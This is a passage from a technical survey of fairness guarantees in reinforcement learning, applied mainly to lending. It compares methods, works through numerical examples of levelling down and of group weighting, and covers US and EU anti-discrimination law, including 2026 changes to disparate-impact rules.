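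If the required minimum reward α is unattainable, the algorithm still returns a mixture, but some groups fall below α. The user can avoid choosing an unattainable α by maximising the lowest group reward instead. Every group then gets at least as much reward as it would under any policy that rewards all groups equally.

### How the guarantees compare

| Method | When fairness holds | What it needs in advance | Scale | If it cannot certify a fair policy |
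|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative set, Satija and colleagues | In every episode, with probability 1 − δ | A policy known to be fair by some margin | Small tables of states | Runs the starting policy |
| Explore-then-commit, Wen and colleagues | In every episode, with probability 1 − δ | A policy that is fair under any transitions and tries every action | Small tables of states | Cannot start without the exploration policy; with it, some policy always passes |
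| Stepwise conditions, Deng and colleagues | Nearly, after many episodes | A minimum probability for every transition | Small tables of states | Issues no certificate and acts on its estimates |
| L-UCBFair, Yin and colleagues | On average in the long run; good episodes offset bad ones | Suitable features, and a fair policy that exists but need not be known | Continuous states and actions | Issues no certificate and adjusts its penalty |
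| ELF, Weber and colleagues | For the returned model, with probability 1 − δ | Records of past decisions and their effects, in an unchanged world | Many kinds of model, but single decisions | Returns "No Solution Found" |
| Learner and regulator, *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* | On average over the final mixture of policies | Solvers for the learner's and the regulator's problems | Millions of overlapping groups, large state spaces | Returns a mixture that leaves some groups below the minimum |

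## Is a policy from the set fair to the people it affects?

A policy in the conservative set keeps the groups' average returns within ε of each other. It can still leave everyone badly off, treat two identical applicants differently, or be based on a model that doesn't fit the people it describes.

### Equality by making one group worse off

The bank can close a gap by raising the lower return or lowering the higher one, and it chooses whichever is more profitable. Suppose it makes one decision per applicant, the two groups are equally large, and the threshold is 0.1. In group high, 60 per cent of people have a good score, compared with 30 per cent in group low. Everyone else has a poor score. Nine in ten people with a good score repay, as do seven in ten with a poor score. With interest of 0.2 on a principal of 1, the bank earns an average of 0.08 on a loan at the good score and loses an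 average of 0.16 on one at the poor score.

| Policy | Loans per person, group high | Loans per person, group low | Bank's profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.036 |
| Most profitable fair policy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.028 |
| Fair, with neither group below the first row | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.020 |

Turning away a good applicant costs half as much as lending to a bad one, so the most profitable fair policy rejects a third of the good applicants in group high. These rejections do not benefit group low.

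Philosophers call this levelling down. Satija and colleagues concede that their method can level down, and they caution against using the method where this notion of fairness is unsuitable. Levelling down occurs in their own examples. In a grid of four rooms, one group moves reliably and the other erratically, and the fair policy sends the reliable group to the goal by a longer path. In RiverSwim, requiring fairness more than halves the steady group's return without raising the erratic group's.

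One defence is that a lead can itself be harmful, as when two groups compete for the same jobs, but this is less convincing for loans. A better reply is that the condition also permits levelling up, which in the example costs the bank only another 0.008 per applicant. The bank could require levelling up by adding a floor to the linear program, so that each group's pessimistic return must be at least some fixed number, such as its past approval rate. This constraint is linear, and on the good event the true return also meets the floor. The starting policy would have to exceed the floor by some margin, for the same reason that it needs a margin in fairness.

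### Rewarding the worse-off group

Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, criticise Satija and colleagues on this point and replace the constraint with a reward. Their agent earns credit for the lender's profit, for the sum of the two groups' qualifications (credit scores, for example), and for a small difference between them. If the sum and the difference have equal weight, the two terms combine, because

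Y₀ + Y₁ − |Y₀ − Y₁| = 2 min(Y₀, Y₁).

The agent can then increase its reward only by raising the lower of the two numbers. Blandin and Kash prove that the best policy under such a reward never leaves the disadvantaged group worse off than the lender's most profitable policy would.

Their proof uses expected totals, but their reward measures the difference between the groups within each run, so chance can break the guarantee. Suppose the most profitable policy gives the disadvantaged group 0 and the advantaged group 11 half the time, and 10 and 0 the other half. Another policy always gives both groups 3. The lower of the two totals averages 0 under the first policy and 3 under the second. If profit carries little weight, the agent picks the second, and the disadvantaged group's expected total drops from 5 to 3. The problem mostly disappears if each number is an average over a large population.

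They tested the idea on a small lending problem with two time steps, and compared it with a constraint adapted from Wen and colleagues that considers the credit scores of qualified applicants. In one scenario, the constrained lender made poor decisions about the advantaged group, which lowered its scores, and both groups were worse off than under the most profitable policy. The overall gap did not shrink, because the constraint ignored unqualified applicants. All four of the new rewards that included profit raised both groups' scores.

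The bank loses control over the size of the gap. If we apply the equal-weight reward to loans in the example above, the gap is 0.30 when the weight is below 0.04 and zero when it is above. No weight makes 0.1 the only optimal gap. The theorems also concern the best policy, which the agent reaches only after it has learned, so they do not protect the people it learns from.

Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) generalise the approach in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They let society choose a welfare function, which combines the groups' returns into one score for the agent to maximise. The utilitarian function takes the average return, and the egalitarian function takes the lowest. Others lie in between and give more weight to gains for worse-off groups. If the score rises whenever any group's return rises, switching away from the highest-scoring policy cannot help one group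 without hurting another.

In RiverSwim, the agent can choose a separate policy for each group, and neither choice limits the other. Maximizing any such welfare function therefore means choosing the best policy for each group, as an agent that ignored fairness would, and the gap stays at 2.77. People who object to inequality only when reducing it would help somebody will accept this, but those who think the gap is bad in itself will need a constraint.

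The learning guarantee also differs. With high probability, every policy that the algorithm of Cousins and colleagues proposes for use achieves close to the best possible welfare, and the number of exploratory actions is limited. But those exploratory actions need not be fair, whereas the conservative set's fairness guarantee covers exploration too.

### Changing the environment

Sometimes the designer can change what causes the gap. In the first lending example, with two applications, the whole gap of 0.15 loans came from rejections that lowered scores in group low. If the bank could keep rejections from affecting scores, for instance by not reporting them, group low would receive 1.15 loans, the same as group high. The extra loans would all go to people with a score of 5, on whom the bank loses 0.04 per loan, so the change would cost the bank 0.006 per person in group low.

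Satija and colleagues suggest research in this direction, in which a designer pays to alter the transition probabilities and looks for the best combination of environment and policy. They warn that past experience can become obsolete when the environment changes. In the example, the bank would have to discard its records of rejections in group low, but it could keep those of granted loans if it was sure nothing else had changed. Satija and colleagues expect progress mainly where the designer can tolerate some unfairness during learning.

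### Treating equal applicants differently

A certified policy can treat people with the same file differently by group, as when the bank granted every loan in group B but only 77 per cent in group A. According to LexBlog's summary, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on grounds including race, religion, national origin, sex and age. If A and B are racial groups, this policy looks like a clear violation of the Act.

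Federal rules also used to give lenders a reason to worry about unequal outcomes. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule removing this "effects test" from the regulation and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the official page for the regulation, the rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which lenders had used to help disadvantaged groups. Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programs. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the ban as applying to for-profit creditors.

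Other federal agencies have taken the same position on disparate impact. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing such claims. Under the CFPB's position, a US bank does not have to close a gap that a neutral rule produces, and it may not close one by treating racial groups differently, which is almost the reverse of what the conservative set assumes.

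The position could change. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued on 29 October to overturn the changes. States can also set their own rules. New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the lenders' argument that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

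European Union Council Directive 2000/43/EC prohibits direct and indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in access to goods and services, and Directive 2004/113/EC does the same for sex. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Both directives allow member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantage, but they do not give banks general permission to set different standards by group.

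A group-blind policy avoids direct discrimination, but it can leave everybody worse off. In the table above, a blind bank has to lend at the same rate to everyone with the same score. Its most profitable way to reduce the gap to 0.1 is to lend to a third of the people with good scores and nobody else. Group high then receives 0.2 loans per person and group low 0.1, and the bank's profit falls to 0.012. Group low receives two-thirds fewer loans than under the group-dependent fair policy. The bank could instead reach the same gap by lending to everyone with a good score and two-thirds of those with a poor one, but it would lose 0.023 per applicant.

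The set of blind policies is also harder to search, because it is not convex. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) notes that removing sensitive features does not prevent unfairness if an algorithm can use other features as stand-ins for them. For example, a policy that depends on postcode can treat racial groups very differently without using race.

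### Groups of unequal size

The population weights that Satija and colleagues use for unequal groups make equal treatment look unfair, as we saw earlier. They also make very unequal treatment look fair. Let 90 per cent of applicants belong to group high and 10 per cent to group low, with two applications each. If members of group high receive 0.2 loans on average and members of group low 1.8, the weighted returns are

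0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18.

The weighted gap is zero, but the gap per person is 1.6 loans. The weighted condition compares the total number of loans going to each group, so it favours the smaller group. With a threshold of 0.1, no one in group high could expect more than a third of a loan, even if everyone in group low received both loans. If group low were the larger group, the limit would apply to group low instead.

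The fairness threshold may not limit the gap between two small groups. If each makes up 5 per cent of applicants, neither weighted return can exceed 0.1, so one group could receive every loan and the other none without breaking the threshold. With two equal groups, the weights halve both returns, which has the same effect as doubling ε.

Comparing totals might make sense if two communities shared a fixed fund, though even then most people would expect the larger community to receive more. The original condition avoids these problems because it compares per-person averages.

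### What averages can hide

An average of 2.5 loans over five applications could mean that half of a group receives five loans each and the other half receives none. Individual fairness, the usual alternative to group fairness, requires similar people to receive similar treatment.

Cimpean and colleagues tested how group fairness and individual fairness relate. In one simulation, an agent built a team of 100 employees from applicants modelled on the Belgian population. When they trained it only to hire well, it scored close to perfect on five measures of fairness between men and women, but lower on both measures of individual fairness. When they trained it to hire men and women at equal rates, it still scored low on one of the individual measures. In a second simulation, about detecting credit card fraud, even the group measures often gave conflicting results.

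Their results also suggest caution about individual fairness, because agents that did well on one measure of it did badly on the other. One measure compares the policy's treatment of every pair of people, and the other compares each decision with those for the five most similar people. As published, the pairwise measure penalizes any difference in treatment, even between people who are not similar, so a policy scores best by giving everyone the same chance. This is different from treating like cases alike, and it may explain some of the conflict between the measures. Cimpean and colleagues suspect that the good pairwise scores in fraud detection are misleading, since an agent that lets most transactions through treats nearly everyone the same.

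Group averages can also hide differences between subgroups. Suppose Black men and white women each receive 0.8 loans on average, Black women and white men each receive 0.2, and the four subgroups are equally large. Men, women, Black applicants and white applicants then all average 0.5. Cimpean and colleagues point out that fairness over a long history also doesn't guarantee fairness over any shorter part of it. If the bank makes up for early refusals with later loans, people who give up after the first refusal never receive those loans.

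The bank can answer part of this objection by adding conditions for particular subgroups or steps, as the stepwise and intersectional methods do. These conditions are linear, but they make policies harder to certify. Individual fairness is harder to add. To limit the difference in treatment between people with scores of 5 and 6, the bank would have to compare ratios of the linear program's unknowns, and that comparison is not linear.

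An example from Cousins and colleagues also gives a reason not to judge each decision by itself. Two groups want opposite actions in the same state, but one group has already received a reward before reaching it. The egalitarian policy favours the other group, to a degree that depends on the size of the earlier reward. A rule based only on the current state could not compensate for that reward.

### When the model does not fit

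The certificate depends on people's groups being recorded correctly. Suppose a tenth of the people in each recorded group really belong to the other one, and the bank makes a single group-blind decision. Mixing the groups pulls their averages together, so the recorded gap is only 80 per cent of the true one. A policy that just meets a threshold of 0.1 may therefore have a true gap of 0.125. If a share m of each recorded group is wrong, the bank can compensate by lowering the threshold from ε to (1 − 2m)ε, but only if it knows m. This correction does not cover group-dependent policies, which also give a misrecorded person the treatment meant for the other group.

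The model also leaves out competition between applicants. Suppose a college with 50 places certifies a policy of admitting everyone with probability 0.6, so the calculated gap is zero. If fifty people from group high apply first, about 30 get in. That leaves about 20 places for the fifty people from group low who apply later, so their chance of admission is about 0.4. Blandin and Kash account for one way earlier applicants affect later ones by including the lender's remaining cash in the state. Satija and colleagues could not do the same, because they assume that every episode starts afresh from a known distribution, and the cash would depend on earlier applicants. Their own college example raises a further difficulty, since favouring one group can encourage more of its members to apply.

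When transition probabilities change, old data make the bank overconfident in its estimates. Suppose it has seen 10,000 rejections in group low at some score, and 60 per cent of them lowered the score. Then a recession raises the true probability to 0.9. After another 1,000 rejections, the bank's estimate is still only about 0.63, and the actual error is more than six times the confidence radius, which is 0.04 in the earlier two-application example. Using only the latest 1,000 rejections would correct the estimate but widen the radius to 0.14, which might leave no policies in the set. The bank could then grant every loan, which is fair however scores move.

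The harm from a bad reward depends on whose reward it is. If the bank's objective is biased, the certified gaps still stay within ε. Cimpean and colleagues found something similar without a certificate when they gave their hiring agent a bonus for hiring men. The group measures barely changed as long as the agent was also optimising fairness. But if the applicants' reward is wrong, the certificate bounds gaps in the wrong quantity.

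For example, a bank could measure each group's outcome by counting loans. In the scenario from Blandin and Kash's comparison where the constraint harmed both groups, every loan lowers a disadvantaged applicant's credit score by a point, even if the applicant repays, unless the score is already at the minimum. Lending equally to both groups would then satisfy Satija and colleagues' condition while steadily damaging one group's credit. The bank could use Song and colleagues' method to certify credit scores as a second task, but it could then satisfy both conditions by rejecting everybody, which is levelling down again. Requiring a minimum number of loans would prevent that but would lower the disadvantaged group's scores, so somebody still has to decide how much damage to a credit score a loan is worth.
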